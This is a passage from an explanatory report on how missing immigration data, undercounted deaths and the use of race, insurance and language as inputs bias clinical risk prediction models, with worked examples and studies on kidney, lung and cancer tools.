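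Surnames are even weaker evidence of immigration status, because someone who arrived last year can have the same surname as someone whose grandparents were born in Texas. Cancer registries still use surnames to help estimate where patients were born, because birthplace is missing for 31% to 49% of cases, depending on the type of cancer. Al-Rousan and colleagues point out that the measured differences in cancer incidence and survival between immigrants and US-born people depend on the method used to fill these gaps.

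Proxies for legal status can also miss changes in it. A 1986 law gave legal status to about two million Mexican immigrants, and Al-Rousan and colleagues describe a recent study that used it to test a common proxy. The proxy hardly changed, whereas direct measures showed the expected change. *Using machine learning to impute legal status of immigrants*, which covers guessing status in a national health survey, cautions that errors bias later analyses if the people wrongly classed as undocumented differ from those who really are.

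### Searching codes and notes

Doctors sometimes mention a patient's migration in a note, so a program could search for it. Garies, Meaney and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status*, tried this at a large family practice in Toronto. They had questionnaire answers from 12,998 patients, 44.5% of whom were born outside Canada. They tested two programs on patients they had held back from training.

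| | Text search with 17 patterns | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of immigrants identified (sensitivity) | 5.2% | 53.1% |
| Share of those identified who were immigrants | 96.8% | 72.6% |
| Share of Canadian-born patients correctly left out | 99.9% | 83.2% |

The text search was almost always right when it flagged someone, but it missed 19 of every 20 immigrants, mostly because their notes didn't mention migration. The machine-learning model found more by using indirect clues, including country names, age, a diabetes code and the words "latent" and "pylori". Those two words probably come from tests for latent tuberculosis and a stomach bacterium, which doctors order more often for people from some countries. An immigrant who rarely sees a doctor has had fewer of these tests, so their record looks more like that of someone born in Canada. Garies and colleagues conclude that neither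 method is accurate enough for practice. Even a perfect version would identify only birthplace, and many people born abroad are citizens.

Coded fields also rarely record immigration status. Garies and colleagues mention that only 1.6% of patients in a large UK primary care database had a code for it. That figure comes from a study limited to people in England aged 65 and over, *Identifying social factors amongst older individuals in linked electronic health records* (Jain, van Hoek and colleagues, 2017). Pathak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) covered all ages in *Development and Validation of a Primary Care Electronic Health Record Phenotype*. They found a migration code for 3.6% of UK patients in 2018, when 14.2% of the population was born abroad. More than half of the migrants they identified over the whole study period were identified only by a code for a first language other than English.

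Pathak and colleagues suggest that family doctors record migration mainly when it affects care, such as when a patient needs an interpreter or comes from a country with a higher risk of some disease. Doctors also have more chances to record it for people who attend more often. A study of migrants identified from these records may therefore describe those who have settled in and use the health service, and leave out the recent arrivals and people without papers who have the most trouble getting care.

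### How many people stay away

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid care or benefits they are entitled to because they fear immigration consequences. Much of the US research concerns "public charge", a rule under which the government can refuse permanent residence to immigrants it thinks are likely to depend on public support. In September 2018, the government proposed counting the use of more benefits, including Medicaid.

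Haro-Ramos and colleagues tested whether the announcement changed how emergency patients paid. They compared the change in "self-pay" visits, which no insurer covers, among likely undocumented patients with the change among US-born patients. In percentages calculated from the published counts, self-pay rose from 7.6% to 10.1% of visits by likely undocumented patients and from 5.8% to 7.1% of visits by US-born patients. The increase was about 1.2 percentage points larger in the first group. After adjustment for age, language, hospital and other factors, the difference was 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 2.47), or about 1,755 visits.

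The size of the effect depends a good deal on the adjustment, but its direction is credible. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement, and the share of likely undocumented patients' visits paid for by emergency Medicaid fell by a similar amount. Other events in 2019, such as announcements of immigration raids in large cities, may have added to the fear.

There is little sign that these patients stopped coming. Their visits averaged about 5,570 a month before the announcement and 5,680 after it, while visits by US-born patients fell by 8%. The insurance field in their records did change. A model that treats emergency Medicaid as a sign of undocumented status would miss the patients who were frightened enough to refuse it.

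Emergency care is the hardest kind to put off, so the effect on other care could be larger. Yoo (2026), in *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care*, used a survey of 21,133 immigrant adults in California from 2019 to 2022. Overall, 15.7% said someone had asked them for a Social Security number or proof of legal status when they tried to get medical services or enrol in school. The rate was 21.7% for noncitizens and 11.8% for naturalised citizens.

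After adjustment, people who had received such a request were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have delayed or gone without needed care (4.2 to 8.0), but no more likely to lack a regular place of care. These results are consistent with requests deterring people from particular appointments without ending their relationship with a clinic, but Yoo stresses that the survey can't show whether the request or the missed or delayed care came first. The question also didn't separate clinics from schools, and only about one in ten of the people contacted took part. People too afraid to approach a clinic at all would have had no request to report, so the comparison may miss the strongest cases of avoidance.

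Lai and colleagues had a more detailed measure of legal status, from interviews with 5,513 Latino immigrants in 2015 and 2016.

| | Naturalised citizen | Permanent resident | Temporary status | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up in the past year | 77.7% | 68.7% | 59.3% | 52.0% |
| Flu vaccination in the past year | 47.3% | 40.4% | 34.4% | 29.5% |
| Mammogram in the past two years (women 40 and over) | 84.7% | 76.8% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
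| Insured | 90.9% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| Has a personal doctor | 72.3% | 58.0% | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| Average number of chronic conditions reported | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Average age | 52.9 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 39.2 |

People with temporary permission to stay used preventive care about as little as undocumented people, but a yes-or-no field for "undocumented" would group them with citizens. Undocumented respondents reported half as many chronic conditions as citizens. Age explains part of this difference, since the undocumented respondents were almost 14 years younger, but missed diagnoses may also contribute.

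The differences in the table do not measure fear. When Lai and colleagues adjusted for insurance, usual source of care, income and other factors, the gap in flu vaccinations disappeared and the gap in check-ups shrank, although citizens still had 2.7 times the odds of having had a recent mammogram. Legal status affects care partly through insurance, so adjusting for insurance removes part of the effect of legal status.

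Estimates for insurance enrolment are higher. *The role of nonfinancial factors* (Hong and Hopkins, 2026) describes how the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation, treats the chilling effect on enrolment among households with immigrants. Hong and Hopkins class this effect as "large", meaning more than ten percentage points, though they intend the category only as a rough guide. In one survey they cite, 9.6% of adults in immigrant families with children said that someone in the family had avoided Medicaid or the related children's programme for fear of losing a future green card. The survey recorded reported avoidance, not a measured fall in enrolment.

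### Enforcement and Medicaid data in 2025 and 2026

Immigrants have had more reason for this fear since January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security withdrew guidance that had told its officers to avoid enforcement at hospitals and clinics wherever possible. The same year, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid gave enrollees' data to the department, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, the government had told enrollees that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement.

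Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the sharing of their residents' data (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*, 2025). In late December he allowed the sharing of six items to resume: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*). The California Department of Health Care Services told its members that the ruling covers only people not lawfully residing in the country, but that it did not know how the government would apply it.

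Despite the limits, Medicaid officials improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which passed the data to the analytics company Palantir, according to court filings revealed in July 2026 and described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). In September, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas (*California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, Becker's Physician Leadership). *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Law360) reports that Chhabria also told the two sides to agree on the exact scope of the order and was unsure how it should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

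Immigration status is on the list of items that ICE may receive, but the Medicaid claims that researchers use to study immigrants' health don't include it.

There is little evidence on whether visits fell. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, which Al-Rousan and colleagues cite, 12% of immigrant adults said that concerns about immigration status had led them to avoid applying for help with food, housing or health care, and 11% had stopped taking part in such programmes. The survey did not count visits. A simple comparison of visits before and after 2025 would be hard to interpret in California, which stopped enrolling new undocumented adults in full Medicaid in January 2026. Fewer visits could reflect lost coverage, fear or both.

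Either cause could make models trained on older records less accurate, because a missed appointment may now indicate higher risk than it did then.

### Outcomes that happen somewhere else

When people who avoid hospitals become ill, the diagnosis a model uses as its label may be recorded late or never. Lai and colleagues cite research in which undocumented Latina women with breast cancer had more advanced disease at diagnosis than documented Latina women. If a model is trained to predict cancer diagnoses within two years, a woman with a tumour who waits three years to see a doctor is labelled as healthy in the training data.

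Others get care that doesn't appear in the hospital's records. *Evaluating Emergency Department Utilization among Undocumented Patients* studied patients of a clinic for undocumented immigrants. To find out whether these patients had been to an emergency department, the researchers had to match clinic and hospital records by first name, last name and date of birth. Such matching fails if one office records both of a patient's surnames and another only one. A hospital that doesn't try to match records will miss these visits, just as Duke's records missed some readmissions to other hospitals.

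An immigrant who becomes seriously ill may also return to their home country and die there. The death then never enters US records, so the person still appears to be alive. Demographers call this error "salmon bias", after the fish that return to their birthplace to die.

### Deaths that a search can't find

Hospitals know about deaths on their own wards. For deaths after discharge, researchers often use the National Death Index, a government register of deaths in the US, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands since 1979. They submit identifying details and get back possible matches. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort*, a comparison of mortality sources, reports that searches of the index find 87.0% to 97.9% of deaths, and that a Social Security number is the most important item for a match.

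*Mortality ascertainment of participants in the National Wilms Tumor Study* (Cotton, Peterson and colleagues, 2007) tested the index against known deaths. The researchers were following children who had joined kidney cancer trials between 1969 and 1995, and their staff requested news of each child every year. They sent the index the details of 789 people who had died between 1979 and 2001.

| | Known deaths | Found by the index |
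|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 551 | 92.0% |
| Black | 147 | 89.1% |
| Hispanic | 72 | 76.4% |
| Born in the US | 623 | 91.2% |
| Born abroad | 23 | 56.5% |
| Social Security number on file | 183 | 96.7% |
| No number on file | 606 | 87.8% |

The index made no false matches among 1,052 people who were still alive, so its errors were all missed deaths. Hispanic ethnicity, foreign birth and a missing number each independently lowered the chance of a match, so collecting more numbers would not have closed the whole gap. The figure for people born abroad is based on only 13 matches out of 23, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 74%. Cotton and colleagues presume that many of these children returned to their home countries after treatment.

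The data are old, and they concern children whose parents often hadn't yet applied for a Social Security number for them. Most US-born adults have one, so a missing number may be an even stronger sign of immigrant status in an adult cohort today.

Cotton and colleagues also tested whether the index could make up for lost contact. Ten years after enrolment, they had lost touch with 9.5% of White and 25.9% of Hispanic participants, and with 12.2% of those born in the US and 35.5% of those born abroad. Based on death rates in the rest of the study, they expected 79.3 deaths among all 2,351 people whose fate was unknown, but they found 18 in the index. The expected number may be somewhat too high, because families are quicker to report a death than to report that a child is well. Even so, the people who were hardest to follow were probably also the hardest to find in the index, so it did little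 to fill the gaps in follow-up.

*Survival Differences among Native-Born and Foreign-Born Older Adults in the United States* used a better source for older immigrants, Medicare records linked to Social Security files. One part of Medicare charges a monthly premium and ends enrolment when the payments stop, so people who have died do not stay on the list for long. But this helps only with immigrants who can join Medicare, and undocumented people can't.

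Death certificates list some Hispanic people as non-Hispanic, which lowers the official Hispanic death rate by about 5%, according to *Geographic Heterogeneity in Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in Hispanic Americans*, a study of national death records. A hospital that uses the ethnicity in its own files avoids this error, unless it compares its results with the official rates.

### How missed deaths make a group look healthier

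Suppose a hospital wants to predict death within a year of discharge. It has 1,000 US-born patients, of whom 100 die, and 1,000 foreign-born patients, of whom 120 die. The hospital learns about deaths only from the index, and it finds them at the rates Cotton and colleagues observed.

| | US-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| True death rate | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Deaths found | 91 | 68 |
| Recorded death rate | 9.1% | 6.8% |
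| Prediction of a model without birthplace | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The foreign-born patients are more likely to die but look healthier in the records. The model underestimates their risk by a third, but in a subgroup audit it would appear to overestimate it, because the predicted risk is 8.0% and the recorded rate is 6.8%. If a hospital responded by adding birthplace to the model, the prediction would fall to 6.8% and the underestimate would grow.

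If half of all the deaths happened in the hospital, where staff record every one, the recorded death rates would be 9.6% and 9.4%, and the groups would look almost equally healthy. This problem matters less for models that cover shorter periods, because a larger share of the deaths happen in the hospital. It has little effect on models that predict death during the current stay, but it remains a concern for models of five-year survival.

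Missed deaths may barely change an overall average. In the later kidney cancer trials, estimated 15-year survival was 85.7% with the researchers' own follow-up and 87.4% when they relied on the index alone for deaths after 1978.

### Whether hospitals should record status

The argument for recording immigration status is that nobody can correct an error without measuring it. Al-Rousan and colleagues argue that poor data hide immigrants' needs from the people who set health policy. Garies and colleagues add that clinics could plan their staffing and notice who was having trouble getting care if they knew which patients were immigrants.

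The case against recording immigration status is that the information can hurt the patient. Garies and colleagues list discrimination, loss of privacy and contact with immigration officials among the dangers, and quote advice to leave status out of a record when the risks outweigh the benefits. Using proxies for status does not remove these dangers. A program that infers status from notes does so without asking the patient, and the more accurate it is, the closer the hospital comes to holding a list of undocumented people. If patients learned of such a list, more of them might stay away, which would make the data worse.

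Al-Rousan and colleagues want better data, but they say that federal surveys and administrative systems should not collect more immigration data until Congress forbids the use of federally collected health data for civil immigration enforcement. They think promises by agencies are not enough, because a single administration reversed the earlier ones. They also want immigrants to help design the questions, and accept that people may not trust a new law immediately.

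Denmark, Sweden and Canada link migration histories to health records for whole populations, with strict rules on access. Danish researchers can study illness and death by country of birth and length of residence without relying on surnames or on what a doctor happened to write down. But a central register would also be the most useful source for an immigration enforcement agency, and Al-Rousan and colleagues do not think the US could simply copy the model.

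A more modest option is to ask a question that is less risky for patients to answer. The Toronto practice asked patients only whether they were born in Canada and let them decline. More than 16,000 answered yes or no, while 164 answered "don't know" or preferred not to say. This suggests that most people will answer a mild question in a safe setting, but two thirds of the practice's patients had never completed the questionnaire, and undocumented patients in the US have more to fear.

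Hospitals could also record the obstacles that immigration status creates instead of the status itself. In the survey that Lai and colleagues analysed, permanent residents had twice the odds of a recent check-up compared with undocumented immigrants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for insurance, usual source of care and other characteristics. A model that already included whether a patient was insured, had a regular doctor and had recently put off care might therefore gain little from adding legal status. This information would also be far less useful to an immigration officer. It would improve the model's inputs, but the hospital's data would still be missing the deaths of patients who went home to another country.

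## Leaving race, insurance and language out of the model, or putting them in

A hospital that knows who is insured and who has trouble getting care has to decide whether its risk model should use that information. Adding insurance to the model corrects the predictions if uninsured patients fall ill more often than insured patients with the same record. It makes the predictions worse if both groups fall ill equally often but doctors diagnose fewer of the uninsured patients.

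### When insurance tracks illness

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 patients with identical recorded inputs, group A has 800 patients, 10% of them uninsured, and group B has 200, 40% of them uninsured. Over the next year, 10% of insured patients and 20% of uninsured patients in each group will need a hospital stay, and the hospital will record every stay.

| Predicted risk | A, insured (720) | A, uninsured (80) | B, insured (120) | B, uninsured (80) |
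|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with neither variable | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Model with race | 11% | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| Model with insurance | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| True risk | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

As in the background section's example, adding race to the model corrects the group averages (11% and 14%), but only adding insurance also corrects the individual predictions. With race in the model, a subgroup audit by race would find no error, even though the prediction is wrong for every patient.

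The choice matters more when help is scarce. Suppose a nurse has time to call 160 patients. With race in the model, the 200 members of group B have the highest predictions, so the nurse calls only them and reaches about 22 people who will need a hospital stay, but none of the 80 uninsured patients in group A. With insurance in the model, the nurse calls the 160 uninsured patients, half from each group, and reaches 32 people who will need a stay. Calling patients at random would reach about 19.

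### When insurance tracks missed diagnoses

Suppose that 20% of these patients will develop an illness, regardless of group or insurance, but doctors diagnose 90% of the insured patients who have it and only 50% of the uninsured. By the detection formula, the recorded rates are 18% for insured patients and 10% for uninsured patients.

Without insurance as an input, the model predicts a risk of about 16.7% for everyone, which is somewhat too low. With insurance, it predicts 18% for insured patients and 10% for uninsured patients, which is half the true risk for the uninsured group. Adding race instead causes a similar but smaller error, with predictions of 17.2% for group A and 14.8% for group B. Both changes would look like improvements if the model were tested against the recorded diagnoses.

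Real data often combine the two situations. If the true risks are 10% for insured and 20% for uninsured patients, and doctors detect 90% and 50% of cases, the recorded rates are 9% and 10%. Adding insurance then moves the uninsured patients' predictions in the right direction, though not nearly far enough. In general, it does so only if

(true risk if uninsured ÷ true risk if insured) × (share detected if uninsured ÷ share detected if insured) > 1

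Here the product is 2 × 0.56, or about 1.1. If doctors detected only 40% of cases among the uninsured, the product would be about 0.9, and the model would rank the uninsured below the insured even though their risk is twice as high.

Including the same variable therefore improves a model if the variable tracks illness, but makes the model worse if it tracks under-recording of the outcome. Including it can also help when an input is under-recorded. If one group's records often lack a diagnosis, a model that includes group membership can learn that a missing diagnosis is weaker evidence that a patient in that group does not have the condition, provided that the outcome label is accurate.

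### Family history and colorectal cancer

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer, an input that is less informative for Black participants than for White participants. Their data came from 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black and the rest White, who had joined a research cohort in the southeastern United States, mostly through community health centres. Over ten years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed the cancer. But 5.9% of Black participants reported a close relative with it, compared with 8.4% of White participants, and Black participants were more likely to answer "don't know".

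After adjustment for age, White participants with a known family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer as those without one (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so a reported family history gave no useful information. A race-blind model that also included the usual risk factors gave family history a single odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants.

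The researchers then added two terms to the model, one for being Black and one for being Black with a known family history. Family history now had an odds ratio of 1.80 for White participants and 1.80 × 0.56, or about 1.02, for Black participants. Among people without a known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

Race adjustment hardly changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall (p = 0.057) and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. It had a much larger effect on who would be selected. The Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Judging from the cancer rates, about 72% of the people who developed the cancer were Black, so the race-blind model selected too few Black participants. It also underpredicted their risk, and race adjustment improved calibration for both groups.

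Zink and colleagues attribute the weak family history signal largely to under-reporting. A rough calculation suggests that under-reporting can't be the whole explanation. Suppose half of the Black participants with an affected relative failed to report it. They would make up only about 6% of those without a known history, which would lower an odds ratio of 1.74 to about 1.66, still far above 0.98. Some participants may also have reported a history wrongly, for example by confusing one cancer with another.

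Family history also doesn't explain most of the change in who was selected, because about 94% of Black participants had no known family history, and the general term for race raised the predictions for all of them. The researchers think this term also reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment. The case for using race in this model doesn't depend on knowing the exact mix of causes, because the label came from cancer registries and death records as well as surveys, and the results held under other definitions of the outcome.

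### Cancer recurrence and lung screening

Better predictions for one group can come with more errors for another. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, an insurer and hospital system. Within three years the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The table shows the errors when a predicted risk of 5% or more counts as high.

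| | Recurrences missed: without race | Recurrences missed: with race | False alarms among patients without recurrence: without race | False alarms among patients without recurrence: with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

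Adding race narrowed the gaps between groups in missed recurrences but did not reduce the overall rate, which was 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it. By a rough calculation from the published rates, each model missed about 34 recurrences. Adding race raised the number missed among White patients from about 7 to 17 and lowered the number in the other three groups combined from about 27 to 17. These counts are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

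Khor and colleagues also calculated the net benefit, which counts the recurrences found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Including race raised it for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely had a higher net benefit than using either model. The researchers also tried giving every input a different weight in each group, and building a separate model for each group. Both approaches lowered the overall AUROC from 0.75 to 0.73, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients to estimate so many weights.

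Kaiser filled in the race field using preferred language and birth certificates as well as membership data, so the field partly reflected language. Because all the patients had the same insurer, a lack of coverage can't easily explain the differences in recurrence.

Removing race had a larger effect in a model for lung cancer screening. The model estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from three annual scans, and recommends screening if the gain is at least 16.2 days. Race enters the calculation twice. With the other inputs equal, African Americans have a 48% higher rate of death from lung cancer, which increases the benefit of screening, and a 22% higher rate of death from any cause, which leaves less time to benefit.

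Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, removed race from both parts of the model. Among African Americans, the refitted model predicted 72% of the lung cancer deaths that occurred (95% confidence interval 52% to 100%). When the researchers applied it to a national survey, the number of people eligible for screening fell by 39% among African Americans but rose by 108% among Hispanic Americans and 73% among Asian Americans. Hispanic and Asian Americans have lower estimated rates of lung cancer death than White people with similar inputs, although the Hispanic estimate is uncertain.

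Landy and colleagues then tested a compromise that keeps race in the model. It calculates a person's life expectancy once with their own race and once as if they were White, and uses whichever gives the greater benefit from screening. They reasoned that a person shouldn't lose a scan because their group has had worse access to care and so dies younger. Eligibility among African Americans rose by 13%, and nobody became ineligible.

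In their review *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024), Coots, Linn and colleagues object to raising screening rates in this way. Someone whose life expectancy really is shorter, whatever the reason, benefits less from screening but still faces the stress of false alarms and the risk of complications from biopsies. The compromise is therefore a decision about fairness that deliberately departs from the most accurate estimate of benefit.

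### Emergency admissions

The strongest warning against adding race comes from a study of models trained to predict doctors' decisions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used data from 376,211 visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers trained two neural networks to predict at triage whether doctors would admit the patient. Both used age, sex, vital signs, urgency, time and mode of arrival, and main complaint, but only one used race. They trained each model 50 times to reduce random variation.

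Adding race increased the AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.839, but it raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The paper's abstract gives smaller reductions of 1.5 and 3.0 points, which come from an artificial version of the data with racial groups of equal size. Shuffling the race labels in that version nearly eliminated the shifts.

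| Share of admitted patients identified | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 48.9% | 38.9% |

Adding race made the model identify far fewer of the Black patients in the test data whom doctors admitted. It missed about 730 more admissions but raised about 770 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy for Black patients improved very slightly.

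Whether the lower predictions are wrong depends on whether the doctors' admission decisions were right. Doctors admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. Age and urgency explain much of this difference, since the study of laboratory testing at the same hospital found a gap of only 2.7 points between matched Black and White patients. If doctors sent home Black patients who needed a bed, the model with race repeats that mistake. If the White patients had more illness that wasn't visible at triage, its predictions may be more accurate. Licoppe and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations without a measure of need that doesn't depend on the admission decision. They recommend leaving race out of such models unless developers have first tested its effect.

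### What remains after race is deleted

Removing race does not remove the information in variables related to it. If X stands for the remaining inputs and g for a racial group, a well-fitted model without race predicts

P(outcome | X) = Σ P(g | X) × P(outcome | X, g)

The prediction is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by how likely a patient with those inputs is to belong to each group.

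In the Boston sepsis cohort, for example, about 61% of patients with limited English were non-White, compared with about 13% of those proficient in English. Suppose the risk of some outcome were 11% for White patients and 14% for non-White patients, regardless of language. A model that included language but not race would predict 12.8% for patients with limited English and 11.4% for the rest. Its predictions would be too high for White patients with limited English and too low for non-White patients proficient in English.

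Insurance and patterns of other illnesses can stand in for race when it is left out of a model, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025). Leaving race out is even less effective at removing this information from models that read images. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites studies in which AI models identified patients' race from chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds with high accuracy, although people cannot see it in the images.

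When race is removed from a model, related variables replace it to a greater extent in some models than in others. When Landy and colleagues removed race from the lung screening model, the weights on smoking, education and other inputs barely changed. Those inputs could not replace race, so the predictions for African Americans became very inaccurate. In the emergency department, the model without race still identified a smaller share of admissions among Black and Hispanic patients than among White patients. A model without race as an input can therefore still reflect race through related variables, and it can still perform worse for some groups.

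### The kidney equation

The dispute over race adjustment became prominent because of a formula that estimates current kidney function, not future risk. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The older equations also used race, and increased the result for Black patients by about 16%. As Horsfall and colleagues explain, the supposed biological reason was that Black Americans have more muscle, which produces creatinine.

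A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated GFR falls to 20. The adjustment would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so that patient could not yet start. Critics argued that this delayed diagnosis and treatment for a group with high rates of kidney failure. A 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2021) at Harvard Law School, also warned that doctors who build race into their tools risk treating disparities as "immutable facts rather than as injustices that require intervention".

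A new equation without race followed in 2021. In July 2022, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the US transplant system, barred hospitals from using the race-based version. In January 2023, it told them to review their waiting lists and correct the waiting times of affected Black patients (Durham, 2025).

The correction seems to have helped. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the change, using data from January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years according to the medical reference service epocrates. Among Black candidates, the change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*. Other changes in the transplant system could have contributed, but one would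 expect an increase from moving people up a waiting list.

Coots and colleagues defend the accuracy of the old equation. Its developers included race so that estimates would match measured GFR on average in both groups, and the estimates largely did. Creatinine-based estimates that leave out race tend to be too low for Black patients, which can lead to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment. If policymakers want more Black patients to get transplants, Coots and colleagues would prefer them to say so openly and debate the trade-off, instead of using an estimate that makes these patients look sicker than they are.

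A better measurement can resolve much of this conflict. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood, and Coots and colleagues report that an equation using it instead of race is approximately accurate for both groups. International kidney guidelines from 2024 reject race as an input, and Pharmacy Times (2026) describes growing support for combining creatinine with cystatin C when a decision, such as the dose of a drug, needs more precision.

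A lower estimate of kidney function can help a patient get a transplant sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a medicine. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

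### The wider dispute over race adjustment

Besides questioning its accuracy, opponents of race adjustment argue that it can make the effects of poverty or discrimination look like biology. Racial categories are social and match genetic ancestry poorly, as KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out. Adjustment can also attribute a group's past disadvantages to patients who don't share them. In the first worked case, insured members of group B got the same raised prediction as uninsured ones.

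Race in a model can also reflect which patients reached the hospital. An American Heart Association score for patients admitted with heart failure gives Black patients a lower risk of death. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in the data may have been unusually well connected to care, because people who have already seen a cardiologist at the hospital are more likely to get into its cardiology service. If so, the score might understate the risk for Black patients at a hospital that mainly serves people with poor access to care.

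Supporters of race adjustment argue that a difference in risk affects the patient whatever its cause, and that ignoring it leads to worse advice. This argument does not depend on race being biological. The colorectal cancer and lung screening studies are good evidence for the supporters' view, because in both, removing race would have reduced Black people's access to screening.

A diabetes example in the review by Coots and colleagues weakens the arguments for and against race adjustment. They trained two simple models on about 18,000 people in a national health survey. One used age and body mass index, and the other also used race. The diabetes label was fairly trustworthy because it included a blood test for everyone. The model without race was badly calibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. Yet 94% of people would get the same screening advice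 from either model at the recommended risk threshold of 1.5%. Most of the others had risks close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of a blood test are nearly equal. By the researchers' simplified measure, using race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

That result applies to a cheap test that any number of people can have. In a care programme with a fixed number of places, giving a place to one patient takes it from another, so a small error in the ranking can matter a great deal to both.

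Averaging the races, as medical societies now recommend for lung function tests, doesn't avoid a judgement about causes. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the result with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently the expected amount also depended on race, and it was lower for Black people. If the difference results from pollution, poverty or hazardous work, a lower standard hides lung damage. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured how far the new race-free standard moves from the old Black standard towards the old White one:

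φ = (new standard − old Black standard) ÷ (old White standard − old Black standard)

They estimated φ at about 0.62 for Black adults. If the old standards were 3.5 litres for a Black patient and 4.0 for a White patient, the new one would be about 3.8 for both. In effect, the new standard treats 62% of the difference as the result of harmful exposures and 38% as normal variation. Those percentages follow from the way the developers averaged four racial groups, not from evidence about causes.

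The change has drawbacks as well as benefits for Black patients. Studies that Horsfall and colleagues cite predict earlier diagnosis, shorter waits for lung transplants and about twice as many Black adults eligible for disability payments. They also predict that more Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. In one study that gave surgeons hypothetical cases, the change reduced the share who recommended lung cancer surgery for Black patients from 79% to 53%, because the patients' lung function appeared worse.

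A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their standard tools for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi. Two societies refused to remove it from their calculators, one for chest surgery risk and the other for bone fracture risk, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) notes that race-based guidelines for treating heart failure also remain.

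Developers can also remove race from a model without a proper check. The new birth calculator's developers reported that its overall accuracy was similar to the old one's, but Coots and colleagues note that the developers did not publish its accuracy by race.

According to Horsfall and colleagues, a 2024 US government review concluded that the effects of removing race depend on the clinical setting, and a panel of 14 experts advised against removing it without first testing the effects. The evidence supports that advice. The case for removal was strong for the kidney equation, where race made patients look healthier and a better blood test was available. The case is much weaker for lung cancer screening, where race identifies people at higher risk and the other inputs can't replace it.

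### Social variables as inputs

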